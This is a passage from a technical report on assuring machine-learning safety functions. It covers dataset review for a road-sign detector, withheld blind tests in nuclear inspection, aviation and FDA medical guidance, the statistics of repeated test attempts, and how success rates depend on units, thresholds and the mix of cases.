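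The same would happen if labellers always skipped half-hidden stop signs, because a model trained on their work would produce the same labels. Ye and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their model used published scoring rules and had not been trained on the benchmark's answers. However, all five runs used the same model, so the vote would not have removed an error that all five made. A reviewer of road-sign data could also use a source independent of the labels, such as a highway authority's list of sign locations. Matching that list to the car's GPS track would show where the camera should have seen a stop sign.

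### Balance

Developers often balance their training data because rare classes otherwise have little effect on training. If stop signs make up 1% of the examples, a model that misses all of them can still be 99% accurate, and training does little to correct it. With equal numbers of each sign, errors on stop signs affect training as much as errors on speed limit signs.

The reviewer asks for the count in each class, recounts from the label files and compares the result with the requirement. The example fails requirement 4 on this check. The UK regulations define far more than 43 signs, so a dataset with 43 classes cannot contain an equal number of each. Merging the wildlife warnings also removes their separate classes. The reviewer could accept the merger if the vehicle responds to a deer warning and a toad warning in the same way, but the developer should then change the requirement and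 record why. Leaving out surplus speed-limit signs is easier to accept, if the team did not discard the difficult ones.

Test data should not be balanced in this way. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 95% of frames that contain one and reports a sign in 1% of frames that don't, the two limits in the example. In a test of 10,000 frames, half of them with a stop sign, it would make 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, so 99% of its reports would be right. On a road where one frame in 100 contains a stop sign, 10,000 frames would produce 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, so more than half of its reports would be wrong. Balanced training can make this worse by biasing the model toward reporting stop signs, which are far more common in the training data than on the road. The developer may have to correct that bias with data in realistic proportions.

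Hawkins agrees that verification data should not be balanced, and describes a set with extra images of extreme conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. Such a set helps find weaknesses, but its overall score does not measure the success rate on the road. The reviewer should ask the developer to keep the extra images separate from a set with realistic proportions, or to record how much weight each group of images has in the score.

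### Completeness

Requirement 5 demands much more than it seems to. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes, which is more than the number of images in the original dataset. Even if only half of the combinations are viable, the dataset has fewer than two images for each.

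A reviewer could propose a more realistic target, such as covering every pair of conditions. The same list contains 183 pairs, such as heavy rain with a badly damaged sign. The developer would add any larger combination that experts consider especially dangerous. The reviewer would then tabulate the images by condition and look for empty cells. The distribution table in Hawkins's example covers only rain, fog and glare, so the reviewer would have to ask for the other three conditions. An empty cell is a failure unless the developer can fill it, show that the combination does not occur, or exclude it from the operating domain.

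The team in the example had too few images of heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones. It used generative AI to add rain and glare and simple mathematical models to add fog, then checked random samples of the AI-generated images. The reviewer needs to know whether the detector responds to synthetic rain as it would to real rain, which people can't judge by looking at the images. The developer should collect a few hundred real images of stop signs in heavy rain and keep them out of training. If the detector misses fewer signs in those images after synthetic rain is added to the training data, the reviewer can accept the synthetic rain images as training data.

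Synthetic rain in the test data is harder to accept. Hawkins's team also altered images to create rare conditions for its verification data. If the same program makes the rain for both training and testing, a detector can pass by learning how that program draws raindrops. Heavy rain is common in Britain, so a reviewer should insist on real test images of it.

### Separation of the datasets

A test is worth little if the developer trained the model on the same examples. The reviewer asks what rule the developer used to split the data into training and test sets, then searches for images that appear in both. The search has to include near-copies, which simple comparison programs often miss.

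Larson and Leach searched RVL-CDIP for duplicates in two stages. For each test document, their software picked the ten most similar training documents, then compared the details of the pages and their text. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data for 35.2% of all test documents and 82.2% of those in the product specifications category. They counted two copies of the same form as near-duplicates even when people had filled them in differently, because a form's layout reveals its type. In a trial on pairs they had judged by hand, the software made no false matches but missed about one true pair in six, so the real overlap is probably higher. A new random split would not have reduced the overlap, since the duplicates were spread evenly through the collection.

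This problem is hard to avoid with video because a car approaching a stop sign may record it in more than 100 frames. Hawkins does not mention whether the team kept pictures of the same sign together when it set aside its internal test data. If the images came from video and the team chose them at random, neighbouring frames of one sign would almost certainly have ended up in both the training and test data. The developer should divide the data by sign or, better, by route, and the reviewer can check this from the GPS records. The dataset fails if any individual sign appears in both sets or if any test image was made by adding fog to a training image.

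### Change control

Driving datasets change all the time. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel", in which a developer finds mistakes that vehicles make in use, sends the relevant images for relabelling, retrains the model and installs the new version. This improves the function, but the version on the road in June may have been trained on different data from what a reviewer examined in March.

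The reviewer asks for each dataset's version number, change log and digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The reviewer then has the developer rebuild the approved version from its archive and compare the fingerprints. The developer fails this check if the fingerprints differ or if nobody can say which data produced the certified function. The developer and the authority should also agree which changes require a new review. Correcting ten labelled boxes probably doesn't require one, but adding data from a new country or changing the instructions to labellers does.

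The log has to include the software that prepares the images. Larson and Leach found that changing only the program that reads the text on each page altered the accuracy of otherwise identical models by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. An update to the road-sign detector's pre-processing software could have a comparable effect without changing any file in the dataset.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA require

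As Hawkins summarises them, the data clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 require the developer to define a "dataset lifecycle", from collecting data to maintaining them, and to analyse how a fault in the data could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. For example, a car might miss stop signs in heavy rain because the team drove mainly in summer and collected too few rainy images. The developer has to find such causes, specify countermeasures and link each data requirement to the safety requirement it serves. The clauses set no minimum number of images and no maximum error rate.

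A reviewer can check that these links exist, but under the standard, the developer decides how much rain is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm say earlier research paid too little attention to turning such properties into measurable limits. They propose that each safety requirement lead to a number someone can check in the data. They also list the kinds of number developers of driving datasets often specify, such as a minimum count of unique traffic signs.

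The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper's "learning assurance" process is the counterpart of the ISO data clauses. It includes a step called "independent data and learning verification", in which someone confirms that the developer managed the datasets properly and used the right ones for training, tuning and testing. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for dataset verification, but EASA includes independence in the name of the step. In aviation software, this kind of independence usually means separating responsibilities, which a company can do among its own staff.

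EASA also asks whether data are complete and representative, which are different qualities. A dataset with ten images of every condition may be complete, but it is not representative if fog is rare in the operating domain. A dataset that mirrors a year of ordinary driving may be representative but incomplete, because it has no image of a damaged sign in fog. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, reports that the agency's research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) studied practical methods for assessing both qualities, along with how well models cope with new and disturbed inputs. The agency calls these topics central to making assurance practicable. No single figure can show that a dataset is representative, since it may match the operating domain in weather but differ in traffic, light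 or type of road. The developer has to say which characteristics matter and compare them one by one.

The same paper gives a useful rule for AI tools, which developers increasingly use to label images. A tool may not need formal approval if someone independently verifies all of its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should have approval at a level that fits the risk. This would apply to a labelling program whose boxes go straight into the test data.

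EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The part of the Act concerned requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper and opened it to comments for ten weeks. The draft adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

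### How much the reviewer may see

All of these checks depend on access. Among the questions that EASA suggests to aviation authorities are what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review directly. There are roughly four degrees of access:

| Access | What the reviewer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the requirements, instructions and records exist and agree | The documents may not match the data |
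| Samples | Labels, image quality and origin | Duplicates and missing conditions are hard to find |
| The full data | All seven points | Cost, and the risk of a leak |
| Statistics computed on the developer's machines | Whatever the chosen statistics measure | The developer may use other data or alter the results |

A sample is useful only if the reviewer controls how it is drawn. The developer can supply a numbered list of all its images, with their classes and fingerprints, and the reviewer then picks numbers from it at random. If the developer picks them, the sample is not random and the calculation for the 300 labels no longer applies.

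Developers have good reasons to keep their data confidential. A large driving dataset is expensive, and a competitor could train on a stolen copy. The images may show people who never agreed to be in them, which is a more serious problem with medical data. The developer may also have promised its suppliers not to pass the data on. These are strong reasons not to give a reviewer a copy, but much weaker reasons not to let the reviewer look at 3,000 images in the developer's office, under a confidentiality agreement and without taking anything away. The search for duplicates needs the full dataset, but the reviewer's software can run on the developer's computers.

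Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, offer a way to check labels without seeing any images. Their "label-swap audit" uses gradients, which show how each of a model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. For an example with label y, they take the sizes of its gradients g in certain layers and divide them by their sum:

q(y) = |g(y)| / Σ|g(y)|

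The result is a pattern that shows which parameters the example affects most. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, the gradients become very small, but dividing by the sum removes the effect of size and the pattern remains. The audit then has three steps:

1. It averages the patterns of all examples with the same label, which gives one typical pattern for each class.
2. For each example, it finds the other class whose typical pattern is most similar, and calculates the example's pattern again as if it had that label.
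3. It flags the example if the new pattern stands out as a member of the new class more clearly than the old pattern did as a member of the old one.

The developer runs these calculations and sends the auditor 2K + 4 numbers for each example, where K is the number of classes. For 43 types of road sign, that is 90 numbers per image. Li and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct images from such numbers, and gave it more information than the auditor would have. The reconstructions were no closer to the originals than an average image of the class. The numbers still leak a little information, since the program picked out the right image from 1,000 candidates 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

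The audit's count of wrong labels is a minimum. In one set of tests on small photographs in ten classes, using models that had memorised their wrong labels, the audit's estimate was between 54% and 96% of the true error rate. On correctly labelled data, it flagged at most 1% of the examples. A high count is therefore good evidence of bad labels, but a low count doesn't show that the labels are good. The audit is weakest on classes that people easily confuse. In a test with 100 classes, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar ones. Mistaking one speed limit for another is an error between similar classes. Li and colleagues tested only image and text classification, so their results don't cover badly placed boxes or unlabelled signs. Because the typical patterns come from the labels being audited, the audit would probably miss a mistake that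 most labellers make.

The method also assumes the owner of the data calculates the numbers honestly. That is reasonable for a company checking labels it has bought, but a developer applying for certification gains from a low count, and could leave out its worst images or run the audit on a cleaner dataset. The reviewer can make this harder by supplying the software, watching it run and comparing the fingerprints of the files with those of the certified version. The reviewer should also look at a random sample of the images the audit did not flag. The reviewer then has to see some of the data, but viewing a few hundred images on the developer's premises exposes far less than receiving a copy of all 52,000.

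## Whether a withheld test can replace a review of the training data

A developer that doesn't want to open its dataset to outsiders could instead give the authority the finished road-sign detector to test on images the developer has never seen. Nobody would have to trace licences, recheck labels or search 52,000 images for duplicates. Such a test can replace some of the checks in a dataset review, but not the check on whether the training data cover the operating domain, because the test images may leave out the same conditions.

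### How a withheld test works

Someone other than the developer collects the test images, ideally by driving the routes where the vehicle will operate, with the same camera the vehicle will use. People who did not label the training data then mark the signs. The developer should see the labelling rules but not the images. If the developer does not know the rules, the detector might fail only because the developer and the testers disagree about what counts as a sign.

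Both sides also agree in advance on what counts as a correct answer and how the tester will calculate the score. The developer then freezes the detector (stops training or changing it) and gives the tester a copy. The tester runs the copy on its own computers, because if the developer ran the test, it would have the images, and they would no longer be secret for the next version.

After the test, the tester must decide how much to tell the developer. It can report a pass or a fail, an overall score, a separate score for each condition such as rain or fog, or the images on which the detector failed. More detail helps the developer improve the detector, but also makes it easier to fit the next version to this particular test.

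### Blind trials in nuclear inspection

Qualification bodies in nuclear inspection ran secret tests long before anyone used machine learning to find cracks. They traditionally judge the inspection procedure with open trials, in which the inspectors know about the defects, and the inspectors themselves with blind trials. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), or Recommended Practice 13 (RP13), adapts this system to machine-learning models that analyse inspection data.

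Such a function may give a second opinion after a human analyst has finished, point the analyst to suspicious areas, or do the whole analysis alone. ENIQ concludes that it needs qualification in all three cases. Even a second opinion can influence the analyst, who may look less carefully if the software will check the same data.

The company that supplies the inspection first trains the function and freezes it. ENIQ mentions that the supplier could then train a second copy on new inspections alongside the qualified one, but could not use the second copy's results until that copy had passed the next qualification.

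The supplier, or in some cases the plant operator, also writes a technical justification, which collects the evidence that the inspection works as intended. For a learned function, this includes the choice of algorithm, any simulated data and a description of the training data. The description must be detailed enough for the qualification body to judge whether the data cover the inspection's target, contain representative examples of both flaws and sound material, and are free of harmful bias. ENIQ therefore asks for both a secret test and a review of the training data, although the review may rely on the supplier's description.

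The qualification body designs a separate qualification dataset, controls it and uses it for nothing else. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial of the learned function in place of the usual open and blind trials, because the human operator has a smaller role. Human analysts who work with the software still take their own blind test. Merging the trials requires fewer test pieces, but the qualification body no longer hears the inspection team explain its results, so the technical justification has to make up for that.

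To pass, the function might have to find every flaw at or above a set size and measure its dimensions within agreed limits. The trial can also include smaller flaws that the function does not have to find. If it finds most of them, the qualification body knows that the function has some margin. If it finds every flaw just above the set size and none just below, a slightly weaker signal in a real plant might make it miss a flaw it is required to find.

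Under the security rules in ENIQ's general methodology, the qualification body conceals the identification marks on the test pieces, locks away the pieces and their drawings, and supervises the trial throughout. It also ensures that no data leave the site, including in the inspection equipment's memory. This rule matters even more for a learned function, because a supplier could use recordings from the trial to train its next version. Afterwards, the qualification body may tell the supplier how often the inspection succeeded and how large its measurement errors were. If it plans to reuse the test pieces, it gives no information about the defects in them.

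### Holding back part of every flight

Making new test pieces is expensive, and so is flying an aircraft only to collect test images. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose a cheaper arrangement for a function that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss was at Stanford University.

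Under the proposal, a certification team controls the data from every collection campaign. The team may belong to the company or work with engineers whom the FAA authorises to check technical data on the FAA's behalf. It holds back part of the data for the certification set and releases the rest to the developers. All images from a given landing go into the same part, which avoids splitting nearly identical video frames between the two.

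When the developers have a model ready, they give it to the certification team, which runs it on the withheld images and returns the results. If the model fails, the team can describe the failures in general terms but does not hand over the images. For example, it might report that the model often misses runways at long range in low sun. The developers can then collect more images of that kind without learning which images are in the test.

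In the worked example, the certification set has 3,488 real images from nine flights. The developers had 27,509 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones. The paper reports scores of 0.89 for locating the runway and 0.99 for locating its corners, where 1 is perfect, but both come from data that the developers used to choose the model. It gives no score for the certification set, so the example shows how to organise a secret test but not how well the model did on one.

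The certification set grows with every campaign, and its images come from equipment currently in use. However, its independence is limited. The FAA-authorised engineers may work for the developer, and they could face the same kind of pressure as the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. The withheld images also come from the same campaigns as the training images, whereas a nuclear qualification body designs its own dataset and can include conditions that the supplier overlooked.

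### How repeated attempts spoil a secret test

Withheld test data lose their value through repeated use, as development test data do, even if nobody outside the testing team ever sees an image. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a detector, each with a true success rate of 95%, and the tester tries them all on the same 1,000 cases. Each version should miss about 50 cases, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

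√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9 cases, or 0.69 percentage points.

If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate:

95% + 1.87 × 0.69% ≈ 96.3%.

The developer submits this version with an honest record of its score. On 1,000 new cases, its expected score would be 95% again. If the pass mark is 96%, a single version has about an 8% chance of passing by luck, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass.

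Real versions of one detector usually fail on many of the same images, so luck alone would raise the best score by less than in the calculation. But developers also keep the changes that raised the last score and drop the ones that lowered it, so over many rounds the detector adapts to the test. If the tester tells them which images failed, they can adapt it much faster. The overall effect could therefore be smaller or larger than calculated.

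One remedy is to allow fewer attempts. With three versions instead of 20, the chance of a lucky pass falls to about 22%. Reporting only a pass or a fail makes it harder for the developer to adapt the detector to the test, but it doesn't prevent a lucky pass, because a developer with unlimited attempts can keep submitting versions until one passes.

The tester can also raise the pass mark. To keep the chance of a lucky pass among all 20 versions below 5%, it would have to require 96.9%. A detector with a true success rate of 96.5% would then fail a single attempt nearly three-quarters of the time. A larger test is fairer to good detectors because luck affects scores less. With 10,000 cases, the best of the 20 versions would score only about 95.4%. The best protection is to test the chosen version once on fresh cases.

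### What the FDA recommends on test data

Medical developers face this problem often, because images with a confirmed diagnosis are hard to obtain. The American regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, issued guidance in September 2022 on software that marks possible abnormalities in X-rays and scans. The guidance is not binding. It recommends that manufacturers test on data that are independent of the training data and kept apart from them, and it discourages them from using the same test cases repeatedly. A manufacturer that wants to reuse cases should show that this doesn't unreasonably bias the results, and should adopt several controls:

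- It draws the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time, and retires images from outdated equipment.
- It sets a small, fixed limit on how often it may use each case.
- It lets only its regulatory assessment team see the data, and gives the developers nothing more than summary results.
- It logs each use of the data, with the name of the person, the test conditions and the summary results.

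The log should also cover results that the manufacturer never sent to the FDA. With a complete log, a reviewer could see that a score of 96.3% was the best of 20. The FDA also recommends scoring new cases separately from those the manufacturer has used before. If a function finds 97% of the tumours in the old cases and 93% in the new ones, the manufacturer has probably tuned it to the old cases, though the difference could be chance if there are few new ones.

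Under these controls, the manufacturer still holds the test data. The separation is between two teams in one company, so it is weaker than in nuclear inspection, where the supplier never holds the qualification dataset. The FDA relies on the manufacturer to keep an honest log.

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the companion guidance for studies in which doctors use the software, adds that each new study should use new doctors, since the earlier ones may have adapted to the cases. It allows more reuse of old cases when the manufacturer has not retrained the software. If the only change is a new kind of mark on the screen, a study with new doctors and the old cases may be enough.

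In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in general. Under the draft, manufacturers should keep test data locked away and should not clean them, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* (2025). Removing blurred scans from the test data would inflate the score, just as removing blurred road images would. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* adds that the test data should come from different sites than the training data. The FDA has not yet finalised the draft, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that doing so was one of the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months.

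Manufacturers that often update their software can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. In its December 2024 guidance on such plans, the FDA asked manufacturers to commit to recording, and not releasing, any change that fails its test. They may test again if an investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible if a computer crashed halfway through the test, but allowing it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for excuses after every failure. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

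### The argument for testing alone

Suppose the tester has done all this properly, with fresh images, careful labels, a frozen detector and a single attempt. The case for ignoring the training data is then simple:

1. For safety, only the function's behaviour matters.
2. A secret test measures that behaviour.
3. A function that passes the test therefore needs no review of its training data.

Durand and colleagues come close to saying that a withheld test can replace a review of the training data. They treat the model as a closed box and judge it by its performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. In their view, certification requires traceable records of the finished model and the certification set, while records of the training data are good practice but "might not be as critical". They point out that developers could build many different models from the same training data, so examining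 the data doesn't reveal how any one of them will perform.

The first premise is nearly right. If a developer somehow trained an excellent detector on badly labelled images, the bad labels would do no harm on the road. Licences and privacy matter for reasons other than safety, and a test can't settle them. After an accident, investigators would also want to know what the detector had been trained on, to find and correct the cause. But neither point shows that a detector that behaves well is unsafe.

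However, the detector has to work in every condition it will meet over years of use, and the test samples only some of them. A driving examiner also sees only a small sample, but knows from ordinary experience of people that someone who stops at ten ordinary stop signs will almost certainly stop at one with a sticker on it. Nobody can assume this about a detector, so the second premise is much weaker than the first, and it can fail in several ways.

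#### Rare dangerous cases

Suppose one stop sign in 2,000 is on a pole held by a school crossing warden, and the detector misses all of them. A random test of 1,000 signs has a 61% chance of including none of these signs. If it includes one, the miss lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the detector still passes.

Testers can deliberately add rare cases to a withheld test, as nuclear qualification bodies do with "worst-case" defects. These are usually defects that are physically hard to detect, such as a crack at an awkward angle. For learned functions, ENIQ suggests that flaw types that were scarce in the training data may also count as worst cases. A qualification body can only choose such flaws if it knows what was in the training data. This is probably the best reason to review the data even when there is a withheld test, because the review shows testers where the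 function is most likely to fail.

#### Gaps that the test shares

If Xwing had never collected data in snow, neither its training data nor its certification set would have contained real images of snow. The model could have passed without anyone learning how it behaves over a white landscape. To address this risk, Durand and colleagues propose statistical checks on how well the test data cover the operating domain. These checks can only find gaps in characteristics that someone has thought to record.

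The FDA's companion guidance calls the absence of important subgroups from a study "spectrum bias". Collecting the test data at other sites helps, but two hospitals may have the same type of scanner and similar patients. For road signs, the tester should use the definition of the operating domain to list the conditions it includes before looking at the developer's list. Any condition that appears on only one of the two lists deserves attention.

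Some gaps will remain, and ENIQ recommends watching the false-alarm rate closely to notice them in use. An inspection covers far more sound material than cracks, so the function has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a defect. If it starts to receive data unlike its training data, the first symptom is likely to be more false alarms. This is a useful warning, but it won't catch a function that fails without raising more false alarms, for instance by treating every unfamiliar signal as sound metal.

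#### Success for the wrong reasons

The program that recognised bears by the snow around them would have passed a secret test of more photographs of bears in snow. A road-sign detector could make a similar mistake. Most stop signs stand at junctions with a white line across the road, and the detector might respond mainly to the line. It would then do well on a random sample of junctions but miss a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

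A tester can look for this kind of shortcut without seeing the training data, by painting over the signs in some images or photographing signs in unusual places. But there are too many possible shortcuts to test them all, so the tester has to guess which ones to try. A reviewer with access to the training data could count how many of the stop signs have no white line near them. If there are none, the tester knows to photograph stop signs without a line.

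#### Very low failure rates

Durand and colleagues set a limit of one failure to detect the runway in 10,000 approaches. By the 3/n rule also used for label checks, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Their certification set comes from nine flights. They estimate the failure rate in simulation, using an algorithm that chooses which approaches to try so that it finds the edge of the failing region quickly. In their example, they stopped the algorithm early and estimated 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. They use this result to show what a developer could do next, such as switching the detector on only in the last two nautical miles. Evidence for the low failure rate would thus have to come from the simulator, which they say developers should validate with real flights.

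Reviewing the training data wouldn't provide the missing 30,000 approaches either. For nuclear inspections, ENIQ accepts that trials often give only limited information, because a full statistical test would need too many defects. The nuclear industry therefore extends the trial results with a technical justification, showing that an inspection that found the defects in the trial would also have found the others that might occur. In ordinary ultrasonic testing, engineers can often argue this from physics, since a larger crack at the same angle usually reflects more sound.

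That argument is weaker for a learned function, because no engineer chose its criteria on physical grounds. ENIQ expects the justification for such functions to depend more on experiments than on physical reasoning. If the experiments cover only some of the cases, one of the few remaining reasons to expect the function to succeed on the others is that it learned from similar examples. Checking whether it did requires looking at the training data.

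#### Knowing that the test is new

A withheld test also depends on the test cases being absent from the training data. The tester can rule out identical images by collecting the test images after the developer has frozen the detector. But the new images may still show the same signs as the training images, since the developer may have filmed the same streets the year before. A detector trained on images of a particular junction may do better there than at a junction that wasn't in its training data.

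Durand and colleagues deliberately allow this kind of familiarity. They train on all the runways where the aircraft will operate, including those at diversion airports, and call it "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable if the aircraft lands only at those airports. But a good test score at familiar runways is weak evidence of how the system will perform at a new one, so the authority needs a list of the airports in the training data before it can decide where the certificate applies.

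### What the test can replace

The argument for testing alone is strongest when a dataset review is looking for causes of poor performance. If 3% of the training labels are wrong but the detector passes a large, well-labelled test, the errors did too little harm to matter in the conditions tested. The same is true of an unbalanced mix of signs in the training data. A reviewer who can arrange such a test has much less need to recheck thousands of training labels, provided the test labels do not contain the same consistent mistakes.

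The authority still needs to know what the training data cover, where they came from and whether they overlap with the test. The developer can often supply this without handing over images, by providing tables of conditions, lists of routes and the results of a search for duplicates that the reviewer supervises. The FDA asks for much of this information even when the test data are independent. In its guidance for radiology software, it asks where the training and test cases came from, which machines produced the images, how many patients in each set had the disease and how the manufacturer has used the data.

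It makes sense to look at this information before designing the test. If the developer's tables show only 12 images of stop signs in heavy rain, the tester can collect 300 more and score the detector on them separately. If the detector does badly, the authority has found a problem without inspecting all 52,000 images and has a specific reason to ask for better data.

### Whether good data make a secret test unnecessary

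A developer with an excellent dataset might argue that a review of the data can replace the withheld test. If an independent reviewer has confirmed that the data are complete, representative and correctly labelled, a function trained on them should work, and paying for the test seems wasteful.

A withheld test cannot replace a review of the training data because the same data can produce many different models, a point that Durand and colleagues make in favour of testing. One developer might overfit a detector by training it for too long, so that it memorises the examples and does poorly on new ones. Another might choose a model too small to tell similar signs apart. The dataset would be equally good in both cases. ENIQ describes the blind trial as an important final check against overfitting.

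The function can also change after training. Aircraft computers differ from the ones developers use for training, so engineers have to convert the model, sometimes by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them. Durand and colleagues warn that this conversion can affect how well the model detects things, and they calculate the final performance on the converted model. A review of the training data could not reveal a fault introduced by the conversion.

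The reviewer may also have overlooked an important characteristic, such as the reflective coating on newer signs. A fresh set of road images may include newer signs anyway, and the detector's failures on them would then reveal the gap.

ENIQ allows a qualification body to waive practical trials in some cases, for example when a function has already worked in similar settings and the supplier can show that the data it receives have not changed. This exception depends on earlier evidence of performance, not on the quality of the training data. A road-sign detector with a long record in one model of car might qualify for similar treatment in another model with the same camera, but moving the camera from the windscreen to the bumper would be a good reason to test it again.

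## What a success rate measures

Suppose a tester runs the road-sign detector on new images and reports a success rate of 96%. This could mean that the detector found the sign in 96% of the frames that showed one, that it found 96% of the signs at some point before the car reached them, or that 96% of its detections were correct. An authority can't use the figure until it knows whether the tester counted frames, signs or detections, and knows the operating domain, the decision threshold and the rules for counting an answer as correct.

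### Units and correct answers

Developers often count frames because a short drive produces thousands of them. But the vehicle has to respond to signs, and a safety analysis usually needs failures per mile or per hour. Converting between these units requires information about the route. A detector that misses one stop sign in 1,000 will miss one every 500 miles in a town with two stop signs per mile, but only one every 20,000 miles on a road with a stop sign every 20 miles.

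For railways, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) lists several possible measures: the probability of an error, the distance to the obstacle at detection, the time the train would take to reach it, and the reaction time. An error count treats a camera's detection of a fallen tree 50 metres ahead as a success, although a loaded freight train can't stop in that distance. Detection distance is a poor measure when a car suddenly drives onto a level crossing, because nobody could have seen it earlier.

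Someone also has to decide what counts as finding a sign. Hawkins's example uses "intersection over union", which is the area where the detector's box and the labeller's box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width scores 0.6. That detection is correct if the tester requires 0.5 but wrong if the threshold is 0.7. The score is not a distance, so Hawkins adds that the developer must show how the overlap relates to the requirement to place signs within 1.2 metres.

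*Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) covers further choices of this kind. A tester may count a single missed frame in the middle of a long series as an error, or ignore it if it makes no difference to the driving. The tester must also decide how to treat the detector's computing time. Some tests compare each output with the scene at the moment the camera recorded it, which leaves the delay out of the score. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost three metres during a 0.2-second delay.

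### Misses and false alarms

A detector usually gives each possible sign a confidence score and reports only those above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. *TRIM* (2026) reports this trade-off for a program that monitors a 3D object detector and flags its likely errors. When the researchers set the best version to catch 50% of the errors, its false-alarm rate was 24%. That rate rose to 64% when it caught 90% of the errors and 76% when it caught 95%. At 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate of at least 92%, hardly better than flagging cases at random. A developer could truthfully advertise any of these catch rates, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

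The more dangerous error depends on what the system does with the detection and who else is watching:

| Application | Result of a miss | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, self-driving car | The car may enter a junction without stopping | Another car may hit it from behind |
| Automatic emergency braking, human driver | The driver has to brake, as in a car without the system | Another car may hit it from behind |
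| Obstacles, driverless freight train | The train may hit the obstacle | The train stops and runs late |
| Cracks in a reactor component | A crack may grow unnoticed | Inspectors re-examine sound metal |
| Tumours, software assisting a radiologist | Treatment may start late | The patient may have unnecessary tests |

A high detection rate can mislead most in emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448 in which the hazard is braking without cause. The example compares the frequency of such braking with that of rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If all vehicles in a country travel M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is M/A, and the system should brake without cause no more than once in that distance.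 The comparison is strict in one respect, because most unnecessary braking doesn't end in a collision. The calculation doesn't include the share of obstacles that the system detects.

### One rate for the whole operating domain

A success rate also depends on the case mix. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither has made a mistake, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's success rate on a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. To get this figure from either test, the tester multiplies the success rate for each kind of case by its share of the operating domain and adds up the results:

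overall rate = (4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) ≈ 90.7%

A real operating domain has far more than two kinds of case. Wiesbrock proposes describing it as a structured list of everything that can occur, with probabilities for each item and for the links between items, such as season and temperature. Testers can draw representative cases from this model or use it to reweight old results. He sketches a model for automatic trains that covers track curvature, signals, weather and road crossings. But reweighting can't supply a result for a condition that nobody tested, and it makes the estimated success rate less certain when a few test cases have to represent a large part of the domain. The probabilities may also be wrong, although Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough ones gave better estimates than tests that ignored frequency.

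Even a correctly weighted average can hide a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a detector on a large collection of American driving images and counted how many people it found in other images from the collection. It found 65% of the 24,650 people overall, 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. That sample is small, but if the true rate were 50% and the cases were independent, a result this poor would occur less than 1% of the time. Some of the 22 people may have been in the same image, which would weaken the evidence.

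Their method keeps a separate estimate, with its uncertainty, for each situation and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. The combined rate for people was again 65%, but its measured uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple pooled figure, because the method accounts for the situations with few examples. An engineer can use the separate estimates to decide whether to improve the detector, collect more images of fog or keep the vehicle off the road when it is foggy. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, but "fog" could cover anything from a light haze to ten metres of visibility.

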